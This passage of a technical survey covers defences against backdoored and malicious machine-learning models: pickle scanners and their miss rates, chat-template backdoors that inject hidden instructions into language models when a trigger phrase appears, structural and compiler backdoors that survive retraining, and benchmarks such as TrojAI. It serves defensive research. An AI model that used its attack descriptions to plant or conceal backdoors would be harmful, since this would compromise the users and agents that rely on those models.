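Security companies disagree about whether scanners should use a list of forbidden imports or a list of allowed ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a forbidden list can never be complete, because it would have to cover every dangerous function in nearly every Python library. It prefers a short list of allowed imports, since most popular models use the same few. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) replies that a strict allowed list slows developers down and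 encourages them to switch the check off.

Kellas and colleagues found that the scanner ModelScan missed five malicious models because the functions they used were not on its forbidden list. They also found that flair, a text-processing library, turns off PyTorch's own allowed list because its models would not load otherwise.

### What the main tools check

Picklescan and Protect AI's ModelScan are both free. Picklescan reads pickle files, PyTorch archives and NumPy arrays, while ModelScan covers Keras and TensorFlow models too. ModelScan searches the file's bytes for unsafe operations and rates each one critical, high, medium or low. In one example, a TensorFlow model contains operations for reading and writing files, which an attacker could use to copy the user's cloud credentials.

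Fickling, from Trail of Bits, can translate a pickle file into human-readable code. It can also check every import while a model loads and stop loading at the first one that is not allowed.

Hugging Face scans its repository with an antivirus program, a pickle scanner, a tool that finds leaked passwords and keys, and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, treats any code execution as a risk, whatever its purpose. JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds to judge whether it is malicious, because code in model files often isn't, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes a public database of scan results that labels Hugging Face models safe, unsafe or suspicious and lets people dispute a label.

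ModelAudit, from the company Promptfoo, has the longest published list of checks. The company's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes more than 25 scanners for different file types.

| Tool | Formats | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| picklescan | Pickle, PyTorch, NumPy | Imports, against both kinds of list |
| ModelScan | Pickle and its variants, Keras, TensorFlow | Operations on a forbidden list |
| Fickling | Pickle, PyTorch | Imports, against an allowed list |
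| Guardian | Pickle, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, Joblib, llamafile, archives | Any code execution, plus suspicious graphs |
| JFrog | Includes pickle and Keras | Whether embedded code looks malicious |
| ModelAudit | Most of the above, plus GGUF, safetensors and configuration files | Separate rules for each format |

The range of formats a scanner checks matters because pickle is not the only one that can carry code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 Hugging Face files in unsafe formats. Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it checked only pickle-based files. That result is dated because Hugging Face has since added the commercial scanners. The study also counted files that could carry harmful code, whether or not they did.

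### Detection and false-alarm rates

Qin and colleagues compared the three free scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
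| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

The middle two columns leave out files that a scanner could not read. The reported rates imply that ModelScan and Fickling each failed to read nine of the malicious files, and that picklescan failed to read eight. Picklescan's miss rate of zero therefore holds only if the user rejects every file that causes an error. ModelScan also failed to read about 209 harmless files, so the same policy would raise its false-positive rate from 4.9% to about 26%.

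Fickling's result looks very different from its result in a test by its maker, Trail of Bits, where it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The two tests probably used different settings. Qin and colleagues say that Fickling's default list allows only a few built-in Python types, so nearly every real model uses something that isn't on it. Trail of Bits tested a longer list, built from the imports in 3,000 popular Hugging Face files. It also made its malicious files itself, by inserting harmful code into clean ones.

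An earlier test by Kellas and colleagues gave similar results for ModelScan, which missed 9 of 84 malicious models (10.7%) and flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones (6.3%). The two tests are only partly independent, because Qin and colleagues reused all 336 models. They checked the labels and found that one of the "malicious" models was harmless.

DITTO has fewer false alarms because it checks what a file does with its imports. It uses the normal library, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle instructions inside the file, and then simulates them. When the simulation reaches a potentially dangerous instruction, it records the step without executing it. DITTO then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to classify the rest as ordinary loading or not. For one malicious file, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two, the import of `eval` and the call that used it.

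DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. The results in the table come from a DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. In 7 of the 20 false alarms from three runs with the DeepSeek model, the output explained that the file was harmless and then labelled it malicious. An attacker could also include text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO still detected the attack in the one such test that Qin and colleagues describe.

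PyTorch's restricted loader checks imports while a model loads and stops if it finds one that is not on its allowed list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library that made a model and allows only the functions a harmless model from that library should need. It also blocked all the malicious models, but only 51 of the harmless ones.

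### What the warnings on Hugging Face mean

False alarms matter most on a public repository, where nearly all the files are harmless. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's pickle scan results for 8,859 files from popular recent repositories. The scan labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` for its ordinary purpose. Another 685 pickle-based files had no valid scan result.

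Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports much larger totals for Guardian. By April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per flagged model. The count includes every kind of issue, even harmless code that runs when a model is loaded. Childress and colleagues repeat these figures, but their introduction reads as if all the issues were suspected backdoors in the computational graph.

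The totals therefore show how many models contain something that Guardian flags as risky, but not how many are malicious or have a backdoor. Childress and colleagues write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches, even in the suspicious graphs.

### How scanners have missed malicious files

A scanner and a loader can interpret the same file differently. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scan had missed, and Hugging Face quickly removed them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* says the likely reason was an unusual compression format. Picklescan also had trouble with damaged files, because it first checked that a file was valid. A pickle loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so harmful code near the start can run before the loader reaches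 the damage.

Other researchers found similar gaps, and picklescan's maintainer has fixed several:

- GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes a parsing error that affected picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan. Picklescan 0.0.27 fixed it.
- JFrog reported three flaws in June 2025. Two made picklescan fail on files that PyTorch would still load, and the third made it rate a dangerous import as merely suspicious. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three in September.
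- GitLab lists a later detection gap, which version 1.0.3 fixed.

Updated scanners still fail on some malicious files. Qin and colleagues tested the latest versions of the free scanners, and none could read seven known malicious files that hid their pickle instructions. They also found that ModelScan missed attacks that imported functions indirectly. Picklescan flagged those attacks, but only because it did not recognise one of the imports.

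JFrog recommends removing a model if its scan fails for any reason. Picklescan makes this easy to automate because it returns different exit codes for a clean file, malware and a failed scan.

Commercial scanners also miss some attacks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a small test of models for Keras and for Skops, a format for the scikit-learn library. Guardian detected several of the attacks but missed a Keras model that opened a command shell. JFrog correctly labelled the basic Keras test models, both harmful and harmless. Picklescan detected none of the attacks and failed to recognise one malicious pickle as a pickle. Hugging Face shows the most severe label from any of its scanners, so users can still see a warning when one scanner misses an attack that another detects.

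### Why a clean file can still have a backdoor

The backdoored stop-sign network could pass all these checks, because its backdoor is in the weights. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes any code that would run on loading, but it copies the weights, including any backdoor in them.

Unlike most of these scanners, ModelAudit also checks the weights. It looks for output neurons whose weights are unusually large or differ from those of their neighbours, much like the statistical methods for finding backdoors in classifiers. Promptfoo's documentation gives no detection rates for this check. It is off by default for large language models because their weights naturally vary more.

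A weight scanner does not detect code that runs when a model file is loaded. It may even run that code, since it often has to load a model before examining it. Checking the file first or using a restricted loader avoids running the code.

Malicious code in a model file can also replace the model during loading, so a scan of only the original weights would not cover the model the user runs. Trail of Bits uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that could replace the original model with one from the internet in this way, and the scanners there did not detect it.

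### Custom layers and preprocessing

A model often needs code that its weights don't contain. Keras, for example, lets developers define their own layers, and its Lambda layer can store Python code in the model file. Configuration files can also make a library load more code. Protect AI describes a 2025 vulnerability in Keras that let custom layers run any code despite the library's safety features.

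Guardian allows only standard or verified components in such places and blocks any others that could be dangerous. ModelAudit checks Lambda layers, custom layers, and Python files packed inside PyTorch and Keras archives. It also searches configuration files for commands, web addresses and passwords.

Preprocessing code prepares an input for the model, for instance by resizing a picture or rescaling a column of numbers. A saved scikit-learn model can include these steps. ModelAudit checks Skops files for preprocessing components that could run harmful code because of known vulnerabilities.

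These checks look for code that could harm the computer, so they could miss a backdoor in preprocessing code. Such a backdoor could use ordinary arithmetic to alter an input whenever a trigger appeared, without opening a file, contacting a server or calling a forbidden function. To find it, someone would have to review what the code does to the model's inputs or compare the code with a trusted copy.

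### Backdoors in chat templates

The chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends, is a small program that runs every time someone uses the model. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in a model's chat template without changing the weights. When a trigger phrase appears in the user's message, the altered template adds hidden instructions to the prompt, and the model follows them. Without the phrase, the template works normally. The attacker only has to publish a modified copy of someone else's model, which attracts little suspicion because volunteers produce many of the GGUF files people use.

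The team tested 18 models from seven families. When the hidden instructions were to give wrong answers, the trigger reduced the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Other instructions made the models include a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality on ordinary prompts.

The backdoor also worked in AI agents. On AgentDojo, a test of whether agents follow malicious instructions, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on one model, 69% on another and 19% on a third. Without the trigger, it succeeded at most 0.8% of the time. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks outside text such as emails as untrusted, made no measurable difference. The hidden instructions come from the template and reach the model as system instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative.

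The researchers uploaded several models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning, and then removed them. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but the templates contained only ordinary template commands and text. ModelAudit inspects chat templates, but its documented checks look for code that could attack the computer, such as the exploit for a 2024 vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, and not for hidden instructions to the model.

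Scanners for learned backdoors would also have trouble detecting an altered template. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for poisoned training examples that a model has memorised, and altering the template adds none because it doesn't involve retraining the model.

Templates are human-readable text, unlike weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the official one and shows every added line. The tool requires a trusted original and also flags harmless changes, since many companies add their own instructions or safety rules to templates.

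They also suggest searching for templates that look through the messages, test the user's text for a particular phrase and then add system instructions. They say this would have caught both of the poisoned files they evaluated, but that an attacker could disguise these steps. They leave open whether either method would be practical for a whole repository.

In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 different chat templates. That is few enough for a reviewer to check each template and apply the result to every file that uses it. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues published their results.

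## Backdoors built into the architecture, the computational graph or the compiler

Many operations in a model's computational graph, such as adding two lists of numbers or keeping the largest value in a group, have no weights for training to change. An attacker can build a structural backdoor entirely from such operations, so that none of the model's weights encode it.

In general terms, the attacker adds a branch that reads the input and can alter the model's answer. The altered model computes

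f(x; w) + b(x)

where f is the original network, w stands for its weights and b is the added branch. For ordinary inputs, b(x) is zero and the model works as before. When the trigger is present, b(x) is large enough to change the answer. Retraining changes w but leaves b alone.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own photographs to read licence plates on a private road. If one of the drivers had planted a structural backdoor in the model, a sticker beside the plate could make it report the wrong number. Training on more of the company's clean photographs wouldn't remove the backdoor.

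The branch can bypass the network's own layers on a separate path, which tends to stand out in a diagram. Langford and colleagues also describe signals that travel through the ordinary layers and signals that repeatedly leave and rejoin them. They expect the last kind to be very difficult to detect.

### What happens after retraining

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared a structural backdoor with two kinds that sit in the weights. One came from poisoned data, as in the stop-sign experiment, and the other from editing the weights directly. They trained 50 models with each method on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked the best, as an attacker could:

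| Backdoor | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Structural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the structural backdoor worked about as well as poisoning did. The team also fine-tuned models for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, as a later user might. The backdoor in the edited weights disappeared after one pass through the new data, while the one from poisoned data faded gradually and the structural one remained.

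The researchers then took backdoored CIFAR-10 models, reset every weight to a random value and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed both weight backdoors, but the structural one still cut accuracy about eightfold when the trigger was present, down to the level of guessing. In the paper's example, the model identified every triggered face as Will Smith. The structural backdoor also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs.

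This early version recognised only one kind of pattern and couldn't force an answer of the attacker's choice. It also reacted faintly to some ordinary pictures, so training could learn to cancel it. Langford and colleagues removed these limits. Their 12 types of structural backdoor all had a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. They argue mathematically that no amount of training can disable a branch that overrides the answer whatever the weights are.

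Childress and colleagues, whose survey covers this kind of backdoor, report that the work achieved a 96.2% success rate after full retraining on ImageNet. The 2024 paper's experiments mainly used CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of photographs, so the figure may come from the version that Langford and colleagues published in 2025. According to the same survey, Bober-Irizar and colleagues cut attack success from 100% to 2% by removing the branch, but their 2022 paper does not report that experiment.

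### What other scanners would find

A dataset filter cannot detect this kind of backdoor, because a model trained on clean data can still contain it.

Scanners that read only the weights can also miss these backdoors. Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models with the same random seed and found that the weights were identical, bit for bit, so such a scanner must give both models the same score. A less precise branch, which responds slightly to ordinary inputs, does change what the network learns, but a user would probably notice only by comparing the model with a clean one trained the same way.

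Trigger inversion usually follows a gradient, and a fixed condition may not provide one. For example, a branch might add nothing while some measurement of the input is below 0.9 and change the answer completely above that. If the search starts at 0.5, small changes in the measurement don't affect the branch's output, so the branch provides no gradient to show whether to raise or lower it. Neural Cleanse may also miss structural backdoors that only make the answers unreliable, because it looks for a patch that sends every picture to one class.

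Inversion can still work if the branch responds gradually, and some searches don't need gradients. Childress and colleagues describe DeBackdoor, which tests triggers from a large collection of shapes and patterns using only the model's outputs. It could expose a structural backdoor if the trigger resembled one in that collection.

The backdoor branch does nothing on clean inputs, so methods that read activations only on those inputs don't observe its effect. A run-time detector has a better chance if it reads activations at a point the branch's signal passes through, since the branch must eventually affect the model's output.

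Microsoft's scanner relies on poisoned training data that the model has memorised, and BAIT relies on a target sentence that the model has learned. A backdoor built as a fixed branch requires neither, so these leakage tests can miss it. Most model file scanners would also miss it, because the branch consists of ordinary arithmetic and runs no commands on the user's computer.

Testing the model's answers can also miss a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the trigger infeasible to find by queries alone.

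### Can developers spot the extra code?

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a structural backdoor in a model's source code. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In their survey, Childress and colleagues call the participants "professional reviewers", which overstates their experience.

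Participants first compared pairs of models, with one minute to read each, and said which they preferred. They didn't yet know the study was about backdoors. In pairs where one model had a backdoor, they chose that model 12 times out of 36. They usually gave coding style, simplicity or familiarity as the reason. A few noticed the malicious part and dismissed it.

The researchers then explained structural backdoors and gave participants two minutes to look for one in a single model. Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 attempts (37%). (The paper prints a total of 10, but its per-model results add up to 11.) They also suspected something in 10 of 25 attempts (40%) on models without a backdoor, so they were about as likely to raise a false alarm as to find a real backdoor.

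Participants found the backdoor in 8 of 11 attempts on two of the altered models, but in 3 of 19 on the other four. In one of those four, the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters in the malicious lines, yet only one of six participants identified those lines. Participants most often wrongly suspected standard code that downloads pretrained weights, which was reasonable because such code can bring in a backdoored model.

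Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal, because the group was small and the interviews were informal. The time limit also made the task harder than a proper security review. The study does show that a backdoor can look like normal model code to people who write such code. Minimal versions of 10 of the 12 backdoor types needed only 6 to 22 extra lines.

The team also gave the six altered models to two chatbots in January 2024. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors with two of the three prompts, more than the human participants did, but it also often flagged harmless code. Both chatbots are long out of date, and Yan and colleagues' tests on disguised vulnerabilities, in which GPT-5 mini did far better than GPT-4, suggest that a current model would find more.

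### TrojAI's case for leaving them out

TrojAI did not test structural backdoors. Reese and colleagues explain that a buyer can find them fairly easily by inspecting the model. Most models use well-known published architectures, so a supplier would have to justify any deviation, and the buyer can check the network's definition on delivery. Childress and colleagues are much less optimistic and conclude that "scalable and practical defenses remain elusive".

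TrojAI's argument is convincing for standard architectures. Someone who has ordered a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, can obtain a trusted definition and use a program to list how the delivered model differs from it. The user study doesn't contradict this, because its participants had to judge the code by eye, without a trusted copy for comparison.

A difference between a model's architecture and a reference version does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 in PyTorch's public collection differs from both the original paper's design and a popular community version. Developers are used to such discrepancies and seldom investigate them, but inspection works only if someone investigates each one.

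The argument is weaker for an unusual architecture, which may have no published definition. Neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best one, can produce networks with irregular connections and unexplained constants that are harmless. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think simple checks can generally catch structural backdoors, but they warn that a backdoor in one of these networks would be much harder to see.

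An attacker might also interfere with the architecture search itself. Childress and colleagues describe work by Pang and colleagues in which a manipulated search favours designs that are easy to backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried something similar with little success. Their designs barely responded to the trigger, and a few rounds of further training removed the effect. They suspected that their search allowed only designs too simple to hold a working backdoor.

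The two assessments mostly concern different cases. TrojAI's assessment assumes a buyer who knows what the architecture should be, while the survey also covers custom designs and tampered compilers. Neither gives a detection rate for a structural scanner on a large set of models.

The survey wrongly says that TrojAI's round 15, which it dates to 2024, turned from input triggers to structural Trojans. Reese and colleagues list that round as natural language processing and say the programme did not pursue architectural changes. Judging by the order of the rounds, round 15 was the question-answering round that opened in August 2023, which Majurski announced in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* (2023). NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the models in that round as poisoned with a known trigger. TrojAI's scores therefore don't measure how well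 its detectors would handle structural backdoors.

### Comparing a graph with a trusted copy

A graph comparison tool, or graph diff, automates the inspection that TrojAI recommends. The user exports the suspect model and a trusted version to the same format. The tool matches their operations and connections and reports any that appear in only one model. An added branch shows up as unmatched operations even if the weights are normal.

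A reviewer without a trusted copy can still narrow the search. Langford and colleagues observe that an attacker who doesn't know the final weights can't interpret most of the numbers inside a network. The backdoor's branch therefore has to read data with a predictable meaning, such as the raw input, the final output, or the output of layers that training leaves unchanged. A typical model has only a few such places, and the reviewer can trace where the data goes from each.

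Diagrams of a model help reveal backdoors in its architecture, with some exceptions. Netron draws the model's full graph, so a separate branch may be visible. The tool torchviz shows only components with trainable weights, which leaves out most structural backdoors. Langford and colleagues show a diagram of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, in which a harmless part looks a lot like a backdoor.

There are too many suspicious combinations of operations for a scanner to list and forbid them all. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logical component from just four ordinary operations, and thousands more that nearly worked. They suggest rejecting long runs of operations that have no weights unless the combination is on a list of known harmless ones.

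### PAIT-ONNX-200 and the SoccerTwos file

Protect AI's scanner Guardian applies structural rules to models on Hugging Face. PAIT-ONNX-200 covers models in ONNX, an open format that stores the graph along with the weights, and PAIT-TF-200 covers TensorFlow models. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a parallel path from the model's input to its output as the typical sign of an architectural backdoor. It advises users to inspect a flagged model in Netron or contact its creator.

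Palo Alto Networks says that a flagged model contains an architectural backdoor, but a parallel path alone doesn't prove that. Many ordinary networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections, which carry data around one or more layers. A reviewer has to work out what the flagged path computes and whether any realistic input would make it change the model's answer. The company gives no false-positive rate for the rule.

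Rejecting every design with a direct path from the input could also miss some backdoors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues thought that a structural backdoor needed such a path, but Langford and colleagues later showed that a backdoor can work from the network's output alone. In their user study, participants found this kind of backdoor in one of eight attempts.

The best-known file that Guardian has flagged is SoccerTwos.onnx, a public model on Hugging Face. Guardian labelled it suspicious because it appeared to contain an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues treat such files as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden branches. But elsewhere in their survey they call Protect AI's findings "the first confirmed examples" of branches added by a compiler or export tool, a description that fits the evidence less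 well.

A user who can't tell whether a branch is harmful can try to disable it. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the input in a way the attacker could not have predicted, so the trigger no longer matches what the branch detects. This disrupted the backdoors in their tests with little loss of accuracy. The branch remains in the model, however, and an altered trigger might activate it.

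### Fuzzing and formal verification

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of varied inputs and watching for strange behaviour. With a neural network, the tester looks for sudden jumps in the model's confidence or changes in its answer. Fuzzing needs no gradient and can catch a branch that responds to many inputs.

A specific trigger is much harder to hit. Suppose a branch activates only when 40 independent yes-or-no features of the input have the right values, and each value occurs half the time. A random input would have a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of activating it, about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Activating it by testing 1,000 random inputs a second would take about 35 years on average. Childress and colleagues mention ROSA, a tool that guides fuzzing to find backdoors in ordinary software, but say that comparable methods for neural networks are still developing.

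Formal verification can cover every input in a defined range without trying each one. Suppose a graph comparison has found a suspicious branch b. The verifier takes a clean picture x and tries to prove that b(x′) = 0 for every picture x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If the proof succeeds, no picture this close to x can activate the branch. If it fails because such a picture exists, the verifier returns that picture, which is a trigger. Reluplex and its successor Marabou are tools for such proofs.

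The guarantee holds only for changes within the range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the proof covers faint changes across the whole picture but not a white sticker on a dark sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than 0.02. Allowing large changes makes the proof much harder, and existing tools already struggle with large networks.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious components with interval bound propagation, which takes less computation, but they don't test it. The method starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates the range of possible outputs for each operation in turn. If a pixel lies between 0 and 1, for example, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a value between −1 and 1. A component whose output always stays within the same fixed limits is worth inspecting.

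Verification is more practical when the property is narrower than "this model has no backdoor". One such property is that a user's request should never affect another user's answer, even though servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) introduces structural backdoors that exploit batching. Childress and colleagues explain that such a backdoor can reveal another user's output, replace it or subtly bias it. A scanner that tests one input at a time would miss these effects.

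The defence, a program called Batch Isolation Checker, traces how information moves through the graph. It doesn't have to find the trigger, because any route from one user's data to another user's answer counts as a violation. Childress and colleagues also report that 269 real ONNX models leaked data between users by accident, because a misused operation shared information across the batch.

Researchers are extending structural attacks to newer kinds of model, such as vision-language models (*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, 2026). These models will probably be harder to verify because they are much larger than the image classifiers in the early experiments.

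### When the compiled program differs from the inspected model

All these checks can miss a backdoor if the user inspects one version of a model and runs another. A compiler can add a branch after the user has approved the original, and so can a converter, which translates the graph between formats, such as from PyTorch to ONNX.

An attacker can add the branch after training. Langford and colleagues trained a clean ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy and then added branches to it without changing the weights. In eight of nine versions, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It fell to 90.76% in the ninth, whose branch activated too easily on ordinary pictures. Childress and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, called ShadowLogic, that also adds hidden logic after training. The original source code looks clean, and only comparing the exported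 graphs reveals the difference.

*ImpNet* (2022) puts the backdoor in the compiler. The attack succeeded every time on image and text models, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers then used Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, to look for signs of the backdoor in a compiled copy of BERT, a text model. The program's top-level control-flow diagram was the same as a clean copy's. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a part that was already 12,000 lines long.

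The *ImpNet* paper concludes that finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is intractable in general, though possible for someone who knows exactly how the attack works. A user who also had a copy from a trustworthy compiler could see that the suspect program was longer. Without that copy, the user would have no obvious reason to suspect the extra 600 lines.

Langford and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the compiled graph after the compiler has optimised it. This covers more of the supply chain but makes comparison harder, since a legitimate compiler also merges, removes and reorders operations. The reviewer has to separate these changes from malicious ones.

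Developers often make a model smaller by quantising it, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits. Langford and colleagues cite an attack that inserts a backdoor through this step. A scan of the full-precision model could miss the backdoor, so users should scan the quantised version as well.

### Reproducible builds and signatures

Builds are easiest to compare when they are reproducible, meaning that the same source, settings and tools always produce bit-for-bit identical files. Several people can then compile the model independently and compare hashes, which are short values calculated from the files. If one person's compiler has added a branch, that person's hash will differ from the others.

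This only works if the builders don't all use the same tampered compiler. Using separate machines helps little if they all downloaded the compiler from the same compromised source. Childress et al. and Langford et al. both refer to computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the program's source code.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than compilation, but the same idea applies. Childress and colleagues describe a method in which several cloud providers run the same training job and the customer compares their intermediate results. An unexplained difference may mean that one provider has interfered. The customer has to pay for the extra computing, and the method works only if the providers aren't working together.

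Signing a model lets users detect later changes to it, such as altered weights or an added branch. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature doesn't show that the model was free of backdoors when the publisher signed it. The signature also doesn't cover a converted or compiled version of the model, so the new file needs its own signature from someone who trusts the tools that made it.

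None of these checks can detect tampered hardware. Langford and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can put a machine-learning backdoor in the hardware. The model could then give the wrong answer on that chip even if its weights, graph and compiled program exactly matched the trusted versions.

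## How scanners are tested and what their scores mean

Researchers have tested scanners for learned backdoors much more thoroughly than they have tested checks on a model's graph. To test these scanners, they train a large collection of models, plant backdoors in about half, and measure how well a scanner distinguishes the backdoored models from the clean ones. The largest collection comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme. The programme's home page, *TrojAI*, lists four testing partners: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory.

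### How TrojAI tested scanners

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, most devoted to one task. For each round, the evaluators trained clean and backdoored models and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set with the answers so teams could develop detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets on a NIST server. The official results came from the test set. The evaluators used the holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

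Teams submitted each detector as a container, a package that holds a program and all the software it needs. The server ran the container in a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. A team could submit about every 12 hours. Teams did not receive the test models because researchers could then have examined them by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automatic tools.

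Reese and colleagues report 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. The tasks included classifying images, detecting objects, answering questions, playing simple games and recognising malicious files or network traffic. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. The early image rounds each came with about 1,000 training models, while the October 2024 language-model round came with 11 and tested detectors on 136 others. The evaluators provided fewer training models because a real user may have few examples to learn from.

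The evaluators also had to make the backdoors harder to find. In the April 2024 language-model round, the triggers and target outputs were fixed phrases. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase after the word "mercury", which revealed the backdoor. The evaluators then trained models to answer a triggered question correctly and drift into an advertisement for a made-up product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed sentence for a scanner like BAIT to recover.

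BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC in the April round. In the October round, which used instruction-following models, every submitted detector had an ROC-AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 they would have gotten by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

### What ROC-AUC leaves out

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy and set a target of 0.345, half the value for guessing. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty for confident mistakes, for example by keeping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

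Users can't choose a detection threshold from ROC-AUC alone. If a detector gives every clean model a score of 0.90 and every backdoored model 0.91, its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1.0, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 would flag every model.

A milder version of this happened in the August 2024 round on Windows malware. The five detectors that Reese and colleagues analysed had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72. The report's breakdown implies that they classified about 83% of the backdoored models correctly but only 28% of the clean ones. The remaining clean models got a false alarm or an inconclusive score of exactly 0.5.

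A scanner with an excellent ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 99% score lower than every backdoored model. The ROC-AUC is 0.99, but the scanner can't catch any backdoored model without flagging that 1% of clean models. In a repository with 10,000 clean models, that is 100 false alarms.

Developers also differ on what counts as an alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labels each model clean, suspicious or backdoored. In a test on eight language models, it labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". Its false-positive rate was 0% if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100% if "suspicious" counts too.

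### What other benchmarks include

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge covered only image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes its 8,000 networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or everyday objects. The triggers were either random patches or random patterns blended into the whole picture. The organisers fine-tuned each backdoored network from a clean one and trained it to stay similar to clean networks, which made the backdoors harder to detect.

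For the main detection task, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored. The winner had a ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.74 for Neural Cleanse and 0.63 for ABS. Finding the trigger was much harder. In a separate task, which involved marking the position and shape of a patch, the best entry's overlap with the real patch averaged 28%. The competition's rules, published on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page, allowed five submissions a day during development but only five in total on the final test set, which left less room than TrojAI's leaderboard for tuning a detector to the test.

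BackdoorBench, first released in 2022, also focuses on image classifiers but has a wider range of triggers, including slight image warping. BackdoorLLM, from 2024, covers language models. Its attacks include poisoned training data, edited weights, changes to a model's activations while it runs, and poisoned examples of reasoning in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | How the attacks work | Structural backdoors |
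|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Images, text, language models, game-playing agents, security | Mainly poisoned training data | No |
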